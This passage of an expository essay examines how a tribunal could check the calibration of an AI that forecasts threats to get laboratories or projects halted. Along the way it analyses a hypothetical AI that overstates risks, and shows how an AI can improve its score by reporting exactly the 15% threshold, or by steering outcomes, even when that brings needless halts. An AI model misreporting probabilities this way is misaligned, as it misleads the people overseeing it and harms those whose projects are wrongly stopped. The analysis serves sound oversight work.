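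Another possible solution is to score every case but give more weight to extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues tested proper scores that do this and found a bias opposite to that of disaster inquiries, which favor alarmists. If the sample contains no extreme outcome, the best score goes to whoever gave extremes the lowest probability, which favors forecasters who play down the risk. In one simulation, the higher the researchers set the threshold for "extreme", the more often the tests favored a forecast that understated the danger. The researchers concluded that the weighted scores usually offer little advantage over ordinary ones.

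### Pooling similar threats

A tribunal can get more cases by combining records from similar threats. If the AI forecasts ten kinds of laboratory accident and has 300 harm-free cases of each, the tribunal has 3,000 cases. By the rule of three, it can exclude an average rate above 1 in 1,000. But one kind of accident could still have a rate of 1 in 100 if the other nine almost never happened. The 1 in 1,000 limit applies to each kind only if all ten have similar rates, and whether they do is much of what the tribunal wanted to find out.

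Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same difficulty with new software whose developer has a good record. The record may be too short, and the new product may differ from the old ones in important ways. They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building the electronic controls that fly the plane, and note that nobody has a convincing way to measure such similarity. Even if the cases are similar, a short record supports only modest confidence. For an observer who starts with no information, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). By this formula, an AI that has proved reliable on eight kinds of threat would have a 90% chance of being reliable on a ninth.

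Pooling different kinds of threat is easier to defend when the errors come from the AI's general habits. If it overstates the odds of harm about fivefold in bank fraud, laboratory leaks and network intrusions, it probably does so for other threats too. But if it overstates some threats and understates others, a pooled correction could make its figures less accurate.

### Scoring precursors and near misses

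Severe accidents often require several safeguards to fail, and partial failures are much more common than complete ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this fact since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When a reactor has a problem, such as an emergency generator that fails to start, analysts use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that it would have led to reactor core damage. They count the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

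A tribunal could ask a prevention AI to forecast precursors as well as disasters. Suppose a pathogen escapes only if a laboratory's containment leaks, its filter fails and nobody responds to the alarm. For 1,000 laboratories, the numbers might be:

| Event | Chance, given the events above it | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Containment leaks | 1 in 50 a year | 20 a year |
| Filter also fails | 1 in 50 | 2 every 5 years |
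| Nobody responds to the alarm | 1 in 20 | 1 every 50 years |

The tribunal can check the AI's leak forecasts against about 20 leaks a year, but it would expect to wait fifty years for one escape. The registry should list leak and escape forecasts separately to prevent outcome switching.

The last step is the weak point. If the power cut that disables a filter often disables the alarm too, the chance that nobody responds might be 1 in 2. The laboratories would then have an escape every five years on average, but the record of leaks would look the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that safeguards tend to fail together because they share an environment. Even backup programs written by separate teams tend to fail together, since an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Precursor scoring therefore tests how well an AI knows how accidents begin, but the chance that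 they become disasters still comes largely from a model.

### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

If harms arrive slowly, a tribunal will want to check the record as it grows instead of waiting for a fixed number of cases. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this, because someone who keeps checking and stops at the first favorable result has several chances to be fooled. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a standard test that should wrongly declare one forecaster better 5% of the time. When the analyst could also stop at three earlier points in a run of 600 forecasts, the error rate rose to 12%.

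Their alternative works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the baseline is at least as good as the AI. If the claim is true, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every case and reject the claim if the stake reaches 20.

For the Brier score, with the base rate as the baseline and bets that assume the honest AI's figures are right, each outcome multiplies the stake as follows:

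| AI's figure | Base rate | If harm occurs | If no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9% | × 1.75 | × 0.903 |
| 1% | 2.9% | × 0.51 | × 1.0097 |

If the year turns out exactly as expected, the stake grows to about 270. If the harms are evenly spread, it passes 20 about halfway through the cases, and the tribunal can stop there and conclude that the AI beats the base rate. But if every probability were a hundred times smaller, the same sequential test would take about 58 years, because harms would happen less often.

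The method requires no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. But it is less likely than a fixed-length test to detect a real difference, especially when many forecasts are unresolved at the same time, as they would be with one-year deadlines. In Henzi and Ziegel's study of rain forecasts at four European airports, it mostly led to the same conclusions as ordinary tests. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) presents a similar method for checking calibration, which would be better suited to detecting that an AI has begun to overstate threats.

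A positive result shows only that the AI beat the baseline in at least some situations, which Henzi and Ziegel call a minimal requirement. An AI could pass because it forecasts fraud well, even if its forecasts about pathogens are useless. The auditor can test each kind of threat separately, but then the rare ones again have too few cases.

### From mild harms to severe ones

To judge forecasts of a rare catastrophe with any of these methods, the tribunal must assume that skill at forecasting common, mild harms carries over to rare, severe ones. This is plausible when both kinds of harm have the same causes. An AI that can predict from maintenance records which laboratories will have small leaks may also have some skill at predicting large ones. But that skill may not help it predict whether an employee plans to release a pathogen deliberately.

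Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent errors and miss the others, so a program can have a long record of successful repairs while its rarest failures remain unexamined. Littlewood and Strigini caution that predictions from past failures work only if future failures arise in a similar way.

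The tribunal can test the assumption on harms that are common enough to observe. It could ask the AI for separate probabilities of a spill inside a laboratory, a release outside the building and an infection among the public. If the AI is well calibrated for spills but overstates the probability of releases threefold, the tribunal has good reason to distrust its figures for infections. If the AI is well calibrated for both spills and releases, the tribunal has some reason to trust its figures for infections, provided that infections would result from the same kinds of accident.

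## Scoring threats that were prevented

If a tribunal halts a laboratory that an AI has rated dangerous and no pathogen escapes, the halt may have prevented a release, or there may have been no release to prevent. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt, so the AI's forecast has a *missing outcome*.

By halting high-risk projects, a tribunal loses the outcomes it most needs to score an AI's forecasts. Suppose it halts all 100 high-risk projects. The 900 low-risk projects still run, and about nine of them cause harm. On those 900, the honest AI, which says 1%, has a Brier score of 0.0099, and the overstating AI, which says 5%, scores 0.0115. When the tribunal halted nothing, their scores over all 1,000 projects were 0.0249 and 0.0424, so the halts shrink the gap between them by about nine-tenths. An AI that said 1% for the low-risk projects and 99% for the high-risk ones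 would score exactly as well as the honest AI, because only the low-risk forecasts can be scored.

The overstating AI also seems to have prevented more harms than it did. It prevented about 18 among the halted projects, but because it forecast 60 and only about 2 occurred, it seems to have prevented 58.

The tribunal can check a claim like this against earlier years if it has records from before it began ordering halts. The overstating AI's figures imply 105 harms a year without halts (45 among the 900 and 60 among the 100), but the earlier years had about 29 each. This check takes almost no effort, but it works only if the harms are common enough to count and the laboratories haven't changed much. The AI could reply that the danger has grown, and the tribunal would have no recent year without halts to test that against.

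A court could also ask for a *conditional forecast*, which gives one probability of harm if the court refuses the order and another if it grants it. Halted projects can be used to test the second figure, since about 2 in 100 still cause harm. But an AI that correctly says 2% has shown only that it can estimate how well halts work, and its 60% figure for harm without a halt remains untested.

### Selective labels

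Courts that set bail have the same difficulty, because a judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have come to court if released. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which cases get a label, or known outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives the examples of a bank that doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan and an employer that doesn't learn how well a rejected candidate would have worked. The cases with known outcomes then differ from the rest, often because of something the decision-maker saw but didn't write down.

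D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. A prevention AI is tied even more closely to its evaluation data, because its own requests lead to those decisions. The more often it persuades the tribunal, the fewer of its serious forecasts anyone can check.

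Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving extra weight to observed cases that resemble them. If a pollster reaches too few young people, each one who answers can count for more. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why this often fails under selective labels. The method requires every type of case to have some chance of being observed, and some types have none. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Likewise, a tribunal that grants every request above 15% has no unrestricted high-risk projects to weight more heavily.

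### Assuming an outcome

A registry could simply assign an outcome to each halted project in which no harm followed. Both obvious choices are bad:

| How the registry counts the project | Penalty for saying 20% | Penalty for saying 60% | Statement with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0% |
| Harm averted (counted as harm) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 100% |

Counting the project as "no harm" punishes the AI for a warning that the tribunal acted on. Counting it as "harm averted" rewards exaggeration and makes every halt count as evidence for itself. (What an AI would do once it knew the rule is a separate matter.)

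More elaborate methods replace the blanket assumption with a subtler one. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five methods on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020. They trained models to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date. Among defendants who were denied bail, only 0.01% missed one, since nearly all the others were in jail. The five methods treat detained defendants as follows:

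| Treatment of detained defendants | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome, usually "appeared" | They would also have come to court if released |
| Record them all as failing to appear | The judge was right to expect this every time |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the judges, and everyone had some chance of release |
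| Estimate their outcomes from the most similar released defendants | People who look similar in the data behave similarly |

The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model. Reweighting the released defendants, which is supposed to correct the bias from leaving the others out, made almost no difference. Steging and Zbiegień could not say which method was most accurate, because the outcomes needed to compare them don't exist. Even for released defendants, every model predicted poorly, scoring below 12 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

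Scoring prevented threats also raises a legal objection. A detained defendant cannot challenge an estimate that they would have missed court, because nobody can prove what they would have done if released. The owner of a halted laboratory would be in the same position if a registry recorded an estimated pathogen release that never happened. The registry could avoid some of the unfairness by using such estimates only to grade the AI and never as evidence against the laboratory.

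Someone must also decide which outcomes count as missing. When a judge grants bail but sets it higher than the defendant can pay, the defendant stays in jail. Steging and Zbiegień counted these outcomes as missing. The tribunal would have to decide whether to do the same for a project that it let continue under weekly inspections.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some missing outcomes with the experts' judgement. If a model of past decisions gives a case less than a 5% chance of having its outcome observed, their method assumes the experts were right about it. They tested this on data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The method made little difference to overall accuracy on the real data because staff had confidently dismissed few calls. The researchers also tested it on partly artificial data in which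 they had made the confident dismissals correct, and there it prevented the risk model from overrating the risk in those cases.

The assumption is reasonable when experienced people reach the same conclusion independently, but it would be circular for the tribunal. If the judges grant every request because they trust the AI, their agreement only repeats the AI's opinion, and the method would count all 100 halted projects as harms.

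### Bounds on the missing outcomes

Instead of choosing one assumption, the tribunal can calculate the score under the most extreme ones. This is how the registry treats void cases, and Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the first two methods in their comparison in this way, as lower and upper bounds. For the tribunal's year, the bounds on the Brier score are:

| AI | If no halted project would have caused harm | If every halted project would have |
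|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0129 | 0.0729 |
| Overstating | 0.0464 | 0.0264 |

The bounds don't settle which AI is better, because that depends on how many of the 100 halted projects would have caused harm. The honest AI has the better score if the number is 41 or fewer, and otherwise the overstating AI does. The parties can argue about the number using accident records from other countries or from years before the halts. The tribunal doesn't need a precise estimate if everyone agrees that a number as high as 42 is implausible.

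### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Disagreement between judges can reveal some of the missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases at random, lenient and strict judges receive similar cases, and the lenient ones release some people whom the strict ones would have detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used this difference in leniency to compare algorithms with bail judges.

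Chen and colleagues call their method, known as *contraction*, a heuristic. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The algorithm picks the ten it considers riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, and the method treats those ten as detained. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judge released them all. If 9 of them missed court or committed a crime, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge at the same rate of release.

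Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce pretrial misconduct by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 40% fewer people without increasing misconduct. Later researchers applied the same idea to immigration detention.

Contraction tests only discrimination, so the overstating AI would do as well as the honest one. To test calibration, the tribunal can compare the additional harms under a lenient judge with the additional refusals. If both judges receive the same number of requests, then:

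Harm rate = (lenient judge's harms − strict judge's harms) ÷ (lenient judge's refusals − strict judge's refusals)

Suppose that over ten years the overstating AI makes 1,000 requests, all at 60%, and the tribunal divides them randomly between two judges. Counting only harms after a refusal, the results are:

| Judge | Requests | Refusals | Harms after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 50 | 5 |
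| Lenient | 500 | 150 | 23 |

The lenient judge refused 100 more requests and had 18 more harms, a rate of 18%, far below 60%. Chen and colleagues derive a general version of this formula and set out the conditions for using it. Cases must be assigned to judges at random, at least among cases that look alike in the records. The judges must differ in how often they refuse requests. The judge must also affect the recorded outcome only through the decision, so the comparison fails if the lenient judge sends inspectors to the projects she refuses to halt.

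Even if these conditions hold, 18% may not be the rate for all 1,000 requests. Both judges probably halted the most alarming projects, so the comparison contains no outcomes for those. To extend the result to them, the tribunal must assume that the unrecorded facts that made the judges disagree were unrelated to how dangerous the projects were. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of assumption too strong for many uses.

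Without it, the data provide only bounds on the harm rate. The lenient judge's 500 requests include 23 known harms and 350 halted projects whose outcomes are unknown, so the harm rate without halts is between 4.6% (23 out of 500) and 74.6% (373 out of 500). The AI's 60% is inside that range. To rule out 60%, the tribunal would need data from a judge who refused about half of all requests.

If the AI persuades every judge almost every time, there will be few lenient decisions to learn from. The comparison would also fail if the AI could choose which judge hears a request, or wait for a judge who usually agrees with it.

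### When courts moved people whom experts had judged dangerous

Occasionally a court ruling moves a whole group of people whom experts had wanted to confine, including those even a lenient judge would not have moved. The best-known case is Johnnie Baxstrom's. His prison sentence in New York ended in December 1961, but the state kept him in a hospital run by its prison department because psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary (civil) mental hospital. In February 1966, the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection. The state then transferred 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 civil hospitals, where the staff were afraid of them.

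Steadman, in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, reports what happened over the next four years or so. Some of the figures come from a sample of 246 patients, of whom 121 spent time in the community:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Returned to a hospital for the criminally insane | 26 of 967 (2.7%) |
| Had an assault on record, in hospital or outside | 20% of the sample |
| Arrested after release into the community | 21 of 121 (17%) |
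| Convicted after release into the community | 9 of 121 (7%) |

The 121 spent an average of 28.5 months in the community. Only three of their convictions were for felonies. A later count covered violence against people, whether or not it had led to an arrest, and 14 of 98 released patients had been violent. Seven of the 14 had gone back to hospital without being arrested, so arrest records alone would have missed them.

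Pennsylvania had a similar experience after a federal court ruled against its confinement procedures in *Dixon v. Attorney General* in 1971. Thornberry and Jacoby followed 438 of the Dixon patients for four years after their release and found that about 14% had been violent.

The psychiatrists in the Baxstrom case seem to have had some ability to tell which patients were more likely to be violent, although people often cite these cases as proof that psychiatrists can't predict violence. They had recommended that the Baxstrom patients stay in secure hospitals but had approved the transfer of 359 others during the previous two years. Steadman found assaults on record for 20% of the Baxstrom patients and 6% of the approved group. Among those released, police rearrested 17% of the Baxstrom patients and 12% of the approved group. Age probably explains much of the difference, because the approved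 patients were about ten years older.

The psychiatrists gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. If by "too dangerous" they meant that violence was more likely than not, they overstated the risk severalfold. If they meant a risk of about one in six, they were roughly right, and a tribunal with a 15% threshold would have found the decision difficult.

The transfers also weren't a clean test of release. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that about half of the patients were still in civil hospitals four years later. The ruling directly tested the claim that these people needed a secure hospital, and the psychiatrists did badly on that claim. The patients were also middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in institutions. Steadman warned that they weren't typical of new patients, and noted that a group of felony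 defendants he was studying averaged 30 years old.

### Refusing some requests at random

A tribunal could produce this kind of evidence deliberately by refusing a few requests at random. The AI would register its probabilities and submit its 100 requests, and the tribunal would then pick ten projects by lottery to continue without restrictions.

If the overstating AI's 60% estimate were right, about six of the ten projects would cause harm, and the chance of two or fewer doing so would be 1.2%. At the true rate of 20%, about two would cause harm, and the chance of two or fewer is 68%. One year of refusals would therefore probably be enough to reveal the exaggeration.

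The refusals also correct the Brier score. Each refused project represents ten requests, so its penalty counts ten times. If two of the ten cause harm, the honest AI's score for the year is 0.0249 and the overstating AI's is 0.0424, the same as if the tribunal had halted nothing. The lottery requires no assumption about why some requests failed, unlike comparisons between judges.

It is much less useful for detecting small errors. Two harms in ten cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the tribunal would know that 60% is too high but not whether the projects are above its 15% threshold. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% risk from a 10% risk, the tribunal would need about 70 refusals. If the risk really was 20%, about 14 of those projects would cause harm.

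The main objection to random refusal is the harm it allows. Even the ten refusals would lead to about two harms, compared with 0.2 if the tribunal had halted the projects. Unlike patients in a drug trial, the laboratory's neighbors never agreed to take part. A judge would have to tell an injured neighbor that the tribunal had grounds to halt the project but let it run to test a forecaster. Choosing refusals by lottery is also hard to reconcile with the duty to decide each case on its merits.

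Never testing the AI also harms people, though less visibly. If its requests were never refused, an AI that had begun asking to halt safe projects as well could keep getting them halted year after year.

The argument for a lottery is therefore strongest where a harm is limited and the state can compensate for it, as with a bank's losses from fraud. It has almost no force for an engineered pandemic. A tribunal could also restrict the lottery to requests just above the 15% threshold, where its own weighing of needless halts against missed harms should leave it almost indifferent between granting and refusing. But this would test only forecasts near 15%, so it would not test the overstating AI, whose forecasts are all either 5% or 60%.

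### Delays, lesser orders and withheld forecasts

Delaying a halt seems less harsh than refusing one. Suppose the tribunal waits a month before halting any of the 100 projects, and the risk is constant throughout the year. A true annual risk of 60% would lead to about seven harms during that month, and a risk of 20% to about two. Two or fewer harms would make the 60% figure hard to defend, since a result that low would occur only about 2% of the time if the figure were correct.

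Delaying every request by a month provides nearly the same evidence as refusing ten requests for a year, and allows nearly the same number of harms. The evidence comes from exposing projects to risk, and the delay only spreads that exposure more equally. In practice, the delay has the advantages that every applicant gets the same treatment and inspectors can watch for trouble during the month. But if the AI warns of an attack planned for June, a month's delay in January gives the tribunal very little evidence about whether the warning was right.

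A *lesser order* replaces the halt with something milder, such as daily inspections. The Baxstrom transfers were in effect a lesser order for nearly a thousand people. The tribunal could choose at random which projects get inspections and which get a halt, and no dangerous project would run unsupervised. The outcomes of the inspected projects would show the risk under inspection, not the risk with no order, so the AI should give a probability for each order the tribunal might make. If the AI predicts that 40% of the inspected projects will still cause harm and only 5% do, the tribunal learns that the AI overestimated the risk and that inspections may be enough.

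The tribunal could also randomize who sees the AI's forecast. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should treat a prediction tool as an intervention and measure how it changes decisions and outcomes. It mentions a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool that recommended programs for jobseekers, but mostly ignored it.

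A trial of a prevention AI could give half of the judges its evidence and probabilities, and the other half only the evidence. This is easier to defend than refusing requests at random, because a judge still decides every request. If the two groups decide differently, comparing them shows whether the probabilities lead to fewer harms or only to more halts. The trial reveals missing outcomes only if the judges without the probabilities refuse more requests, and it reveals nothing if the judges who receive the probabilities ignore them.

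### Evidence found after the order

An order often leads to a search, which may find a weapon, a written plan or a broken containment seal. The registry can score such a finding, called a *proxy*, in place of the missing outcome.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this is legitimate. Let x be the AI's stated probability and q the proxy, a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is the Brier score with the proxy in place of the outcome:

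Proxy penalty = (x − q)²

This rule is proper only if q, averaged over cases with the same true probability, equals that probability. A proxy may be far off in individual cases as long as its errors cancel out.

Most findings fail this test if the registry scores them as 1 for "found" and 0 for "not found". Suppose inspectors find a serious fault at 40 of the 100 halted laboratories, and half of those 40 would have had a release. The average value of the proxy is 40%, although the true risk is 20%. The honest AI's forecast of 20% and the overstating AI's forecast of 60% are equally far from that average, so both receive an average penalty of 0.28.

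If the registry instead scores a fault as 0.5 and no fault as 0, the proxy's average is 20%. The honest AI's penalty falls to 0.06, while the overstating AI's is 0.22. But this scoring requires knowing that half of the faulty laboratories would have had a release, and that figure can come only from faulty laboratories that nobody halted. The proxy therefore replaces many unknown outcomes with one unknown rate, which is easier to study.

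A panel of experts who have seen the evidence or a group of other forecasters could estimate q. Witkowski and colleagues tested the second approach on 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project. Their proxy was the average forecast, pushed towards 0% or 100% by a fixed formula. Scoring forecasters against this proxy predicted their accuracy on other questions almost as well as scoring them against the real outcomes did.

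The formula might not suit the tribunal because it turns an average forecast of 20% into about 6%. If several AIs all correctly put a project's risk at 20%, the registry would penalize them for overstating it. The plain average avoids this, but if the AIs learned from the same data and share a tendency to exaggerate, the average will also be too high.

Bomb parts and a list of targets prove that someone was preparing an attack when the police arrived, but not that the person would have gone through with it, that the bomb would have worked or that nobody else would have intervened. A search that finds nothing in an apartment is weak evidence of innocence if an account freeze gave the occupant a week's warning.

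The tribunal also needs to know how often inspectors would find the same faults at laboratories that were not halted. If they find faults at 40% of the halted laboratories and at 36% of a random sample of the others, the faults do little to support the halts. If inspectors search only the laboratories the AI targeted, almost any common fault will look like support for the halts.

The registry doesn't need a substitute outcome to score forecasts of what inspectors will find. Before the search, the AI can register, for example, a 70% chance of a broken seal. Halting the laboratory's work doesn't repair the seal, so inspectors can still check the forecast. The score measures how accurately the AI predicts conditions in a laboratory, but not how accurately it estimates how often those conditions lead to disaster.

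### Checking claims of foiled plots

Security agencies have long asked the public to believe that they prevented disasters. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, officials defended the program by saying it had helped stop terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency with access to classified documents and briefings, examined the program's value in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board let the intelligence agencies check its draft for factual errors but didn't show them its conclusions.

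The board's chairman summarized the results for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The board found no threat to the United States in which the records had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It knew of no case where they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

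The board asked what the telephone records had added to what investigators already had, which it could do without denying that the plots were real. The records mostly supplied more leads about the contacts of known suspects, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work, or showed that a foreign plot had no connection to the United States. Ruling out a connection can save investigators time, but the board questioned whether that justified collecting everyone's records.

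One member, Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the board's analysis of the program's effectiveness, Rappler reported. There is room for disagreement because the value of an extra lead depends on what investigators would have done without it, which is another missing outcome. The board put the burden of proof on the government, as the commission on the September 11 attacks had recommended. A later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the successor program had produced only 15 intelligence reports. The FBI said it had received unique information from that program only twice.

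A tribunal could have someone outside the AI's developer review claims of prevented harms in the same way. For each claim, the reviewer would look for evidence that a threat existed, establish what the AI contributed, and ask whether the police or the laboratory's own staff would have acted without the AI. The reviewer should draw cases at random from all the AI's requests, because a list of its successes would leave out the needless halts.

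A review of how much harm an AI prevented does not measure its calibration. An AI may correctly estimate that a laboratory has a 20% chance of a release if it keeps running, but if the safety officer was about to shut the laboratory down anyway, the AI prevented nothing. An AI can also prevent many harms while badly overstating every risk.

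## What happens to incentives when the forecast decides the case

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. But an AI states a threat probability to get a dangerous project halted, so the forecast is meant to affect the outcome. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for a forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts.

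Some of these forecasts make themselves come true. If a newspaper predicts a bank run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. A successful warning instead prevents what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast that leads a government to impose social distancing. In the paper's simplified version, the government acts if the forecast chance of a wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. Any forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low.

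### A warning with no accurate figure

The tribunal's 15% threshold creates the same problem. Take a project with a true 20% chance of harm, and suppose the registry scores the AI's single figure against whatever happens, with or without a halt. At 15% or more, the tribunal halts the project and the chance falls to 2%. Below 15%, the project runs and the chance stays at 20%. No figure the AI could state would turn out to be accurate:

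| AI states | Tribunal | Chance of harm afterwards | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Lets it run | 20% | 0.192 |
| 14% | Lets it run | 20% | 0.164 |
| 15% | Halts it | 2% | 0.037 |
| 20% | Halts it | 2% | 0.052 |
| 60% | Halts it | 2% | 0.356 |

The AI does best by saying exactly 15%, the lowest figure that still gets the project halted. A lower figure would be closer to 2%, but the project would then run, and its outcome would be much harder to predict.

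In this case the distortion is small and the tribunal still makes the right decision. The result is worse for a project with a true 10% risk, which the tribunal should leave alone. The AI's expected penalty is 0.09 if it reports 10%, but only 0.037 if it reports 15% and the project is halted. If a halt always leaves a 2% risk, the AI gets a better expected score by reporting 15% for any project with a true risk between about 4% and 15%.

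An ordinary calibration audit could then do harm. The auditor would find that only 2% of the projects with a 15% forecast ended in harm, and might draw up a correction map that converts 15% to 2%. A tribunal using that map would no longer halt those projects, and their risk would go back up to 20%.

### Why an accurate report rarely scores best

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the general problem. In its model, an expert knows f(x), the probability of the event if the expert reports x, but the person asking for the forecast doesn't. In the paper, a report counts as honest if it is a *fixed point*, where f(x) = x, meaning that the stated probability is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. Its example of a bank run has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the expert could report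 any of the three and be correct.

If the tribunal's reaction changed continuously with the reported probability, at least one report would match the chance of harm after the tribunal reacted to it (a fixed point). The current rule doesn't guarantee one, because the reaction jumps at 15%. Suppose the tribunal instead halts projects by lottery, with the chance of a halt rising steadily from zero at a report of 10% to certainty at 30%. A project with a 20% risk of harm if it goes ahead then has one accurate report, 15.3%. But the AI gets its best expected score by reporting 26.4%, which leaves only a 5.2% chance of harm.

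The reason is in the formula for the expected Brier penalty, which is now (x − f)² + f(1 − f). At a fixed point, its slope is:

f′ × (1 − 2f)

Here f′ is how fast the real probability changes as the report changes. The score's slope is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or the probability is exactly 50%. Otherwise the AI can improve its score by reporting a figure slightly off the accurate one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, setting aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

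They also limit how large the error can be. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the stated and the resulting probability is at most the steepness of the reaction times the distance between the report and 50%. If each extra percentage point in the report changes the real chance by at most a tenth of a point, the steepness is at most 0.1 and the gap cannot exceed five points. In the lottery example, the steepness is 0.9 and the gap is 21 points. With a strict threshold, the reaction is infinitely steep, so this formula does not limit the gap.

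For yes-or-no events, a specially designed proper score can make the gap as small as the court wants, provided the court knows a limit on the steepness. But the stakes must vary enormously. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half, and they prove that every rule with a small gap has this flaw. With three or more outcomes, such as no release, a small release and a large one, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small.

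### Audits with penalties

A court might try to deter misreporting by fining the AI's operator. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) tests this idea in two simple models. In the first, *drift*, the real probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. In the second, *reversion*, extreme forecasts push it towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. An honest forecast here means the probability before anyone reacts, which is closer to what a court wants to know. An audit is more likely to expose a larger misreport, and a forecaster who is caught pays a fixed penalty.

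Chan proves that in both models no strictly proper score makes honest reporting the best choice, whatever the penalty, unless the original probability is 50% or the event is certain to happen or certain not to. The expected penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size, while the gain from steering the decision grows in proportion to its size, so the gain exceeds the expected penalty when the lie is small enough.

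Larger penalties bring the report closer to the truth. Suppose the original probability is 20%, the real probability moves halfway towards the forecast, and the chance that an audit exposes a misreport is the square of its distance from 20%. Under the Brier score, an expert who faces no audit does best by reporting 0%. The best report rises to 5% with a penalty equal to the worst possible Brier score, and to 18.5% with ten times that penalty.

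Whether a forecaster lies by understating or overstating a probability depends on the model of how people react to forecasts. For probabilities below 50%, drift leads to understatement and reversion leads to overstatement, so a court that misunderstands how people react may guard against the wrong kind of lie.

The same audit would help the tribunal only partly. With the tenfold penalty, the AI's best report for a project with a 20% risk is 18.4% instead of 15%. But for a project with a 10% risk, reporting 15% now gives the AI a loss of 0.062, which is still less than the 0.09 for an honest report. The AI would therefore still report 15%, and the project would be halted needlessly.

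Chan proposes dropping the accuracy score and paying the expert a fixed fee, minus any audit penalties. The expert then has no reason to steer outcomes and does best by not being caught misreporting. However, the audit works only if the auditor can recognise a misreport, which comes close to assuming that the auditor already knows the true probability. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm.

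### One figure for each decision

A better approach is for the AI to give a conditional forecast instead of a single number. For example, it might forecast a 20% chance of harm if the tribunal refuses the order and a 2% chance if the tribunal grants it. Both figures can be accurate whatever the tribunal decides. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of future emissions.

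Boeken and colleagues showed that if all anyone knows is which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the conditions it names. For the tribunal, this means the forecast must affect the harm only through the order. Suppose the tribunal refuses to halt a laboratory, but the laboratory's director reads the 20% forecast for that case and replaces the filters anyway. The director's response makes the forecast wrong, as it would a single forecast that wasn't conditional on the order. To avoid this, the tribunal could keep the forecasts sealed until the deadline, or the AI could forecast separately for the case where the laboratory learns of them.

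### Why the AI may prefer the more predictable outcome

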